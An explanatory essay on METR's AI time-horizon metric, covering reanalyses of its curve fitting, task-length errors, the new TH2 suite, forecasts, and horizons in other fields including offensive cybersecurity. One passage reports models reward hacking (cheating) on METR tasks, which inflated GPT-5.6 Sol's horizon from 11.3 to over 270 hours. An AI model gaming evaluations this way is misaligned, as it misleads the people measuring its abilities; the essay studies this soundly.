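Even without the penalty, the curve for Opus 4.6 was fairly flat, partly because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks. Barry tested the effect of these failures by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

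This happens because a logistic curve gives easy tasks a very low chance of failure. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, the predicted chance of failing a one-minute task is about 1 in 870 with a slope of 1, and about 1 in 37 with the slope of 0.53 calculated above. A failure on that task is therefore about 24 times as probable under the flatter curve, so a few failures on trivial tasks can outweigh a lot of evidence from longer ones.

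As the curve flattens, the point where it crosses 50% moves toward longer tasks, as in the example with 12 and 36 hours. Failures on very long tasks could keep it from moving, but TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Barry found a substantial reduction only for Opus 4.6, whose 50% point was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

Kwa describes a related problem in METR's January note. Because METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve, an agent that gets better at tasks it rarely solves can get a shorter 80% horizon without getting worse at anything. For the same reason, a model that matched Opus 4.6 on long tasks and made fewer mistakes on short ones could get a shorter 50% horizon.

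### Five research tasks

METR has made 34 of the 228 tasks public, including all five RE-Bench tasks still in the suite. Excluding these 34 tasks reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the horizon changes by only 5–10%, sometimes upwards.

A drop like this could mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks gave no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Barry attributes almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four tasks. The success rate rose from zero to 100% on one of them, and from 50% to 100% on another, which involves repairing a network's scrambled embeddings. These tasks ask the agent to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at that.

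The comparison is also a poor test for leaked answers. All of RE-Bench is public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole group of long research tasks. The comparison does show how much a few tasks can change the figure, since a handful account for most of the nearly five-hour difference.

### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats the human time for each task as exact. To measure the error in these times, Barry compared how long different people took to complete the same task. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which Barry approximated by the average of the successful times. For tasks that METR had estimated before people completed them, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 64.

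When many task times are too long or too short by chance, the tasks at the top of the list are likely to be there partly because their times are too long, so a strong agent that solves them gets too much credit. The same errors tend to shorten 80% horizons, because the agent fails hard tasks that METR has mistakenly listed as short, at lengths where it should be reliable.

Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This shortens the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%, but some stay above eight hours, so the long horizons don't depend entirely on a few greatly exaggerated task lengths.

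The other correction is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry added random errors of various sizes to the human times, created 200 altered data sets for each size, and fitted the curves again. The horizon grows as the times get noisier, so Barry extended this trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. If adding λ times the existing noise multiplies the horizon by e^(bλ), removing that noise (λ = −1) multiplies it by e^(−b).

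The correction gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. This figure is very uncertain because the correction extrapolates a trend beyond the range Barry could observe. Even within that range, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes lengthened it by 150%. Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60% for leading models.

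### Other curves

The logistic curve is only one way to describe how success falls with task length. Another comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's essay on the half-life of AI agents, which proposes a constant failure rate. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by the same amount:

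p = 2^(−t/h)

The success rate is 80% when t/h equals log₂(1.25), or about 0.32, where h is again the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours. METR's corrected curve for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

Barry fitted a more flexible version, the Weibull curve, which can be written as

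p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. Barry's results for Opus 4.6 correspond to a 50% horizon of about 11 hours 10 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 8 minutes, which implies a k of about one half. The chance of failure per extra minute therefore falls as tasks get longer.

That could happen because some tasks suit agents much better than others, even if agents don't become more careful on long tasks. If each task had its own constant failure rate, agents would do badly on some short tasks and well on some long ones, and the average success rate would fall more slowly at greater lengths. This would fit the finding that an agent's repeated runs on the same task usually end the same way.

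Barry compared 11 alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks, and checking how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, which suggests that METR's separate slopes for each model mostly add noise. The shared-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

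The table lists the main results for Opus 4.6. The approximate figures in the corrected, shared-slope and private-task rows are based partly on percentages in Barry's note.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First published estimate | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Regularization error corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | over 2 h |
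| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| SIMEX, same slope for every model | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

SIMEX hardly changes the horizon from the shared-slope curve, and with SIMEX the two logistic methods differ by only 13 minutes. This is some reason to prefer a figure of around eight hours to METR's 12. But Barry's analysis doesn't account for failed human attempts, and doing so lengthened horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. If the same correction applied here, the eight-hour figure would rise to between 10 and 12 hours.

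All the figures in the table lie within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one only just does. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian took the shared-slope curve as their starting point in October 2026. Their main model comes from item response theory and gives each AI an ability, α, and each task a difficulty, θ:

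log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. In METR's formula, the logarithm of human time replaces θ. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate each task's difficulty partly from which AIs solved it. They relate difficulty to human time with a flexible curve that can rise quickly, slowly or hardly at all, but can't fall. Individual tasks and task families can be harder or easier than the curve predicts.

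The curve described earlier is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, two AIs with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes therefore have similar chances of success on a task of any given length, although their horizons are almost two doublings apart.

The time baseliners spent reading instructions may be part of the explanation. If reading and submitting take up much of a ten-minute task, it may be little harder than a three-minute one.

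The new model predicted unseen results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two curves are nearly the same, so the flat stretch has little effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6.

The flat stretch also distorts METR's trend less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to minutes, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the pair's own horizons did. METR's straight line leaves out the flat stretch, so equal steps on its chart seem to represent roughly equal gains in ability, but the times attached to those steps become unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that suites with longer tasks could contain other flat or steep stretches.

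ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis includes the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the trend. It accounts for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14% but hardly changed the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length, however, would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If they did, METR's figures would understate how long the long tasks take an ordinary professional, and horizons would be growing faster than METR has measured.

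### Critics and replies

Jonas Moss thinks METR's analysis is broadly right, but disputes what it implies about the future. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fits four growth patterns to the TH1.1 results. One is METR's exponential, two are faster than exponential, and one eventually levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching a one-month horizon.

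A METR researcher replied that the alternatives would probably fit worse if Moss included models going back to 2019. Moss added them, and the four patterns still fit about equally well. METR argues on its results page that a pattern that levels off is a poor choice because there is no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth will continue at the same rate.

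Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task almost five times as long. The average success rate across all one-hour tasks can therefore be much lower than the success rate on a typical one. For example, an agent that always solves seven out of ten one-hour tasks and never solves the other three will solve the typical task every time, but a randomly chosen one only 70% of the time.

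Moss thought METR had calculated the horizon for typical tasks. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to an average over all tasks, because they fit it to easy and hard ones together. Moss withdrew the claim but still doubted that the curve represents the average. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for randomly chosen ones. Barry's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that Moss's 5-minute figure is too low because errors in the estimated human times make the tasks look more varied in difficulty than they are.

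The essay on gaming METR's plot counts only 14 METR tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which leading models made most of their progress in 2025. A company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity exercises and machine learning code, perhaps without meaning to influence METR's results. Keeping the tasks private only partly prevents this, because a company can train on similar tasks without seeing METR's. The effect of RE-Bench on Opus 4.6 shows that strength in one kind of work can move a horizon by hours. A trend across many models and several companies is less sensitive to this, but it would still be misleading if all the companies concentrated on the same kinds of work.

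Nathan Witkin's main objection, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Witkin thinks people read too much even into the much shorter 80% horizons. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, but points to similar exponential trends in other fields. In a reply at Transformer, Witkin argues that those measurements share many of the same weaknesses, since annotators often guessed the human times, the tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models intensively for them. If Witkin is right, the agreement between the trends is much weaker evidence than it looks. Reanalysing METR's data can't settle this, because the dispute is about work that METR's tasks leave out.

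Another essay, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues that METR's measure is too strict because people also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate becomes harder relative to human performance as tasks get longer. It instead compares AI with METR's baseliners at each task length and suggests that AI will match them in about 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR considers the baseliners' results artificially low, as described earlier, so matching them is probably too easy a test of human-level ability.

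### Scaffolds and cheating

When METR introduced TH1.1, it also switched the software that runs the agents from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of this switch from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect.

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria | 50% horizon with Inspect |
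|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Some models did better with Vivaria and others with Inspect, but only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts. The gap nearly disappeared on the new tasks, where o3, for example, had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

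METR still chooses a scaffold for each model. According to its results page, the options include the developers' own coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This choice makes an unsuitable scaffold less likely to hold a model back, but a small gap between two models may come partly from their scaffolds. In METR's January note, Kwa writes that he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best one.

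The scoring of reward hacking can make a much bigger difference. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

The higher figure is far longer than the longest task in the suite. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If cheating turns enough failures on long tasks into successes, few failures remain to show where the model's success rate falls below half. The lower figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR believes GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models.

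In an article on the news site gentic.news, Smith reports a smaller gap for the earlier GPT-5.4, from 5.7 hours when reward hacking counts as failure to 13 hours when it counts as success. These figures are less reliable because the article is AI-generated and wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can work on its own.

In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 had been just below that limit, but most of the confidence interval was above it.

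## Tasks of a week and more: METR's new suite of November 2026

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, so the top of that interval reflects the shape of METR's curve rather than the model's performance on tasks that long.

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, too few to reliably distinguish two agents whose horizons differ by a factor of four. Repeated runs on the same task add little evidence. Suppose that an agent either always solves a task or never does, and that one agent can solve half of all 16-hour tasks while another can solve 80%. On a curve with a slope of 1, their 50% horizons are 16 hours and 64 hours. Yet the weaker agent has a 19% chance of solving at least four of the five tasks, and the stronger agent has a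 26% chance of solving three or fewer.

When METR introduced TH1.1 in January, it wrote that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks and that it was prioritizing harder ones.

### Tasks too long to time

Kinniment and colleagues presented the replacement, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), on 20 November 2026. Its longest tasks would take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. The report is about abilities that matter for AI research and development, and METR also tested models on open-ended work that depends on judgment.

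Long tasks are expensive to time. In the 2025 study, about half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. At that rate, METR would need about six attempts to time three successes on one 200-hour task. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, that would be 1,200 hours of paid work, nearly half the hours METR collected for all of TH1. The baseliners would also have to be available for five weeks each, whereas METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task.

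METR formally timed only a few people for TH2, so the lengths of its long tasks are mostly estimates, as they were in TH1.1. If these estimates are about as accurate as the ones Barry checked in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Barry could check estimates only for tasks that people later completed, and estimates for much longer tasks may well be less accurate.

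### About a work week, doubling every 3.6 months

On TH2, leading models have a horizon of about one human work week (40 hours). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them, citing the technology news site The Information. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months.

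A doubling time of 3.6 months means that the horizon grows tenfold in a year. At the two ends of the interval, it would grow between five- and sixfold (4.9 months) or more than fiftyfold (2.1 months).

METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America and Faisal both give it as four when they compare it with the new result. Four months is close to the later TH1.1 estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. For models released since 2024, TH1.1 gave 89 days. The new estimate of about 110 days is between these two, and its interval contains both but not seven months. TH2 therefore supports the view that recent growth has been faster than the trend in the 2025 paper, but it doesn't show that growth is still speeding up.

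If the trend continued unchanged, the horizon would reach 200 hours in July 2027, though METR treats this as a naive extrapolation. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes about 2.3 doublings, so the date would fall in the spring of 2027 at one end of the interval and in the autumn at the other.

A horizon of 200 hours would also match the longest tasks in TH2, and the suite would probably stop giving useful figures well before models reached it. TH1.1 became unreliable at about half the length of its longest tasks. If the same is true of TH2, its limit would be around 100 hours, which models would reach in about five months on the current trend. The real limit depends on how many tasks are close to 200 hours, but METR may need another suite within a year.

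Errors in the estimated times affect the doubling time only if they grow with task length. Suppose the true time T is related to the estimated time t by

T = c × t^a

where c and a are constants. Each time the estimated horizon doubles, the true horizon grows by a factor of 2^a, so the true doubling time is the estimated one divided by a. If the estimates were correct for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 40-hour tasks, a would be ln 20/ln 40, or about 0.81. The doubling time would then be 4.4 months instead of 3.6. That is still fast, and still within METR's interval.

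TH2 could also have a flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes on TH1.1, which would make going from 20 to 200 hours a smaller step than it looks. Fithian recommends checking for this with diagnostic plots whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks.

Models also did worse on more costly tasks in TH2. Cost matters in these tests because METR limits the time and tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) allowed for each run. Under the TH1.1 procedure, staff checked afterwards whether the model's budget had been large enough. An agent that runs out of budget on a five-week task might have finished it with more, and a company that wanted the work done might be willing to pay for the larger budget.

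### A forecast that was too low, then perhaps too high

In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

Cotra had based the forecast on Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing at that rate would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might recently have sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

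A 40-hour work week is at the upper end of the January range and well below the March guess. Models went from five hours to 40, which is three doublings, in about a year, while the long-run trend implied a year and a half or more. The comparison with Cotra's forecasts is loose because they were for software tasks like those in the old suite. A different set of tasks could easily move the figure by more than the gap between 24 and 40 hours.

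Cotra also doubted that METR could create enough similar software tasks to measure the best agents through the end of the year. TH2 extends the range, but METR had to rely heavily on estimated times.

### Whether a month of work is one task

A suite of longer tasks also raises the question of what counts as one very long task. METR excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves, but Cotra argues that most long projects can be at least partly divided in this way.

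Debugging one failing test may take an hour, and splitting the repair among several people would be hopeless because each step depends on everything before it. A simple browser game takes about a day and has parts that people could work on separately, but the parts affect each other. The rules of the game, for example, depend on how the graphics work. Dividing the work begins to help with a month-long project such as an online shop, where one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system. Projects that take years of work nearly always need to be divided. Cotra suggests that a mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture may be an exception.

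If long projects were just collections of shorter tasks, the horizon would stop mattering beyond some length. Cotra gives 80 hours as an example. Agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could then work on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the parts.

"Consistently" is a demanding condition. If a 200-hour project consists of five 40-hour parts, and success on each part is independent of the others, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete the project only about 3% of the time. An agent with 80% success on each part would complete it about a third of the time. If someone can tell which parts failed, three independent attempts at each part would raise the first agent's success rate on the project to about half. In METR's data, however, repeated attempts usually end the same way, so the real gain would be smaller.

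Cotra expects that dividing up projects probably won't work completely. Even on a well-organised project, people benefit from understanding the whole of it, and much of that understanding is never written into the task descriptions. Dividing a six-month project so thoroughly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would, so the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

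One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed a different measure, the calendar time a large team would need. Suppose building a web shop and finding a fault in a complicated system would each take one person 200 hours. They are equally long when METR measures one person's working time. But a team could build the shop in 50 hours, while extra people would hardly speed up the search for the fault, which would still take close to 200. Team time would probably be even harder to measure, because METR would have to pay whole teams, and the result would depend on how well each team worked together.

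### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

A program can check whether software passes its tests, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. This training is harder to use when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. A long horizon on tasks a program can check could therefore overstate how much of AI research a model can do.

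METR tested this with two kinds of work. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the proposals holistically. These researchers design evaluations themselves, so they are well placed to judge whether a proposal would be useful to them. But the scores also depend on the opinions of a small group with its own ideas about what makes a good evaluation.

According to Newsroom America, which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

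These descriptions are hard to reconcile. A proposal could be borderline acceptable without METR choosing to use it, but Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar seems to contradict METR's rating of Opus 5.5. I trust the rating more because Newsroom America quotes METR's own words for it. The rating suggests that models have improved considerably in a year and that the best are now close to the minimum standard.

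It is much less clear how fast they are improving. The ratings rank proposals by quality, but the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, so it can't be turned into a doubling time or compared with the growth in horizons. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

In the other kind of work, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring arguments is closer to reviewing research than to producing it. An AI that runs its own research has to recognise weak arguments, including in its own work, often without an experiment that could quickly settle the matter.

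Philosophy is a demanding test of this ability, but the results are hard to interpret. No program can determine how good an argument is, so the results depend on who sets the standard. A model that departs from that standard may be reasoning badly, or it may weigh considerations differently from the people who set it. Even a model that is clearly weak at philosophy might not be weak at machine learning, where researchers can test many of their ideas.

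Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not involved in METR's report, told MIT Technology Review that the move towards more creative evaluations was welcome and that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was unsurprising. Kapoor also thinks a fuller understanding needs much more work. Two kinds of task are a narrow basis for general conclusions about judgment, but the results make it unsafe to assume that a model with a work-week horizon can also decide which week-long task is worth doing. OpenAI reported a related gap that week between METR's older tasks and the work OpenAI employees assign.

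### What METR needs from the companies

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. Developers often have stronger models that they have not released, so METR's time-horizon chart may lag behind the best models inside the companies.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes an assessment in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information such as how the companies used them internally. That access depended on the companies' cooperation.

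Time is another constraint. METR says its TH1.1 procedure usually takes at least one to two weeks for a nonpublic model. METR must first set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface, then adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. The main test of about 1,000 runs could finish in a day if nothing went wrong, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs that look like reward hacking. A company that gave METR access only a few days before a release would therefore leave too little time for a full estimate, and tasks of up to 200 hours are unlikely to shorten the process.

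METR does not need a developer's permission to test models with downloadable weights, but it must find a provider that runs them correctly and keeps no data. If the provider kept data, METR's private tasks could leak.

These limits leave some recent models without a horizon. In the summer of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as examples on its results page and warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A missing model matters most if it would have had the longest horizon yet, because METR calculates the doubling time from the models that were at the frontier when they came out.

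Needing permission to publish becomes a greater problem when METR uses confidential evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

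METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Outside readers can't examine this evidence to decide which interpretation fits best.

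## The same measure on other tasks: computer use, security work and office jobs

Nearly all the horizons so far come from METR's own tasks, most of them in software. METR and several other teams have also tried the method on other kinds of work. A model might have about the same horizon on that work as on METR's software tasks, or the horizons might differ but grow at about the same rate.

### Published scores from nine benchmarks

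METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares software with mathematics, science questions, computer use, driving and video. Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng used published scores from nine benchmarks rather than testing the models again. They estimated how long the tasks take people, often from little evidence. The table gives eight examples.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
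|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Average of two experts' times for each question |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on sample questions, 24 of 28 answered correctly |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A three-hour exam divided among 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | 8, 20 or 40 minutes, from Kwa's experience of practising for job interviews |
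| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer by looking at the screen | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for a human success rate of 72% |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between the driver's interventions, converted at assumed speeds |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to find both the horizon and the slope of the curve. In those cases Kwa and Cheng assumed the average slope from METR's own suite, about 0.87 in the formula given earlier.

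This assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes and a model solves 80% of them. The odds of success are 4 to 1, so the 50% horizon in minutes is

h = 10 × 4^(1/β)

With an assumed slope of 0.87, the horizon is about 50 minutes. If the true slope is half as steep, the horizon is just over four hours, and if the slope is twice as steep, the horizon is 22 minutes. The slope makes no difference for a model that scores exactly 50%, but the possible error grows as the score moves away from 50%. On METR's own suite, assuming a slope usually gave a horizon within 25% of the full method's result. On LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is much steeper than the assumed one, it greatly exaggerated the lead of OpenAI's o4-mini.

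### Similar growth at very different lengths

In mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons in these areas were doubling every two to six months as new models came out. METR's software result of about 100 minutes was therefore not an outlier.

Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming. A model that could handle a 100-minute programming task could handle only one to two and a half minutes of clicking through programs and websites. OSWorld reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of the failures it sampled. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, though, where agents could read a text version of each page.

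Computer use was improving about as fast as the other fields but was about two years behind them. If time horizons double every four months, a two-year lag is a 64-fold difference. METR had too few fields with short time horizons to tell whether such fields generally catch up or stagnate.

Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Kwa and Cheng counted an hour of driving with Tesla's system as success on an hour-long task if the driver didn't take over. If an intervention is equally likely in every minute, and interventions come m minutes apart on average, the system has an even chance of lasting m × ln 2 minutes, or about 0.69m. The data come from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure is a better measure of Tesla's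 system than of self-driving cars in general.

The measure didn't work for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR doesn't accept this as a horizon, because answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps, and a person can skip through the video. Kwa and Cheng ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another video benchmark and counted only the relevant parts of each video. They still found no clear link between length and difficulty. The price of freelance programming jobs also didn't predict which ones o1 could do.

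METR therefore excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half the models.

Even the benchmarks that pass this test are a sample favourable to AI agents. Like METR's own tasks, they are easy to train on, and people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. METR notes that the benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

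### Security work

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks, which experts estimated would take people between half a second and 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, but horizons were doubling about every five months. Peters presents this as a rough research note, and the follow-up, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), lists weaknesses, including that each model had only one attempt at each task.

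A newer study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten security professionals. It found a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon's doubling time was 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024.

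The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own collection of self-contained security tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It focuses on the 80% horizon and gives models at most 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time.

Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. METR's 50% horizons for the same model suggest an 80% horizon of about 20 to 40 minutes on software tasks, assuming the usual ratio between the two. AISI's figure is fairly close to that, especially since its token limit lowers the models' performance.

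The growth rates agree even better. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model changed this to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI used METR's published results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software over about the same period. METR's suite also contains security tasks, which makes the agreement less impressive. AISI's estimate had also been eight months in November 2025, before a few new models nearly halved it.

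Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than expected from the trend, but AISI can't tell by how much because only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

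AISI's token limit therefore partly determines the level it reports. AISI could also afford a much higher limit. In another study, it allowed 50 million tokens per run, and the average run cost about $10.

These levels are already out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed AISI's hardest simulated network in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result can't be expressed in hours, but it suggests the best models have improved a good deal since the spring.

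### Office tasks and the nearly flat curve

Like METR, the security studies found that models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, when they asked workers to judge AI output in their own occupations.

The researchers, from the MIT FutureTech group, started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. The study covers 6,648 of these tasks, with up to two concrete examples of each, or 12,078 examples in all. Five of the study's 41 models answered each example. People with relevant work experience then estimated how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would see it. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

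The scoring was holistic and drew on over 60,000 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers were usable as they stood, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Starting from a success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered it by about 7 percentage points. The curve for all models together is

log(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t

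where p is the probability of a usable answer and t is the human time in minutes. Setting p to 0.5 gives about 6,000 minutes, a 50% horizon of 100 hours. Setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of less than three seconds, although 99% of the tasks take people at least about six minutes.

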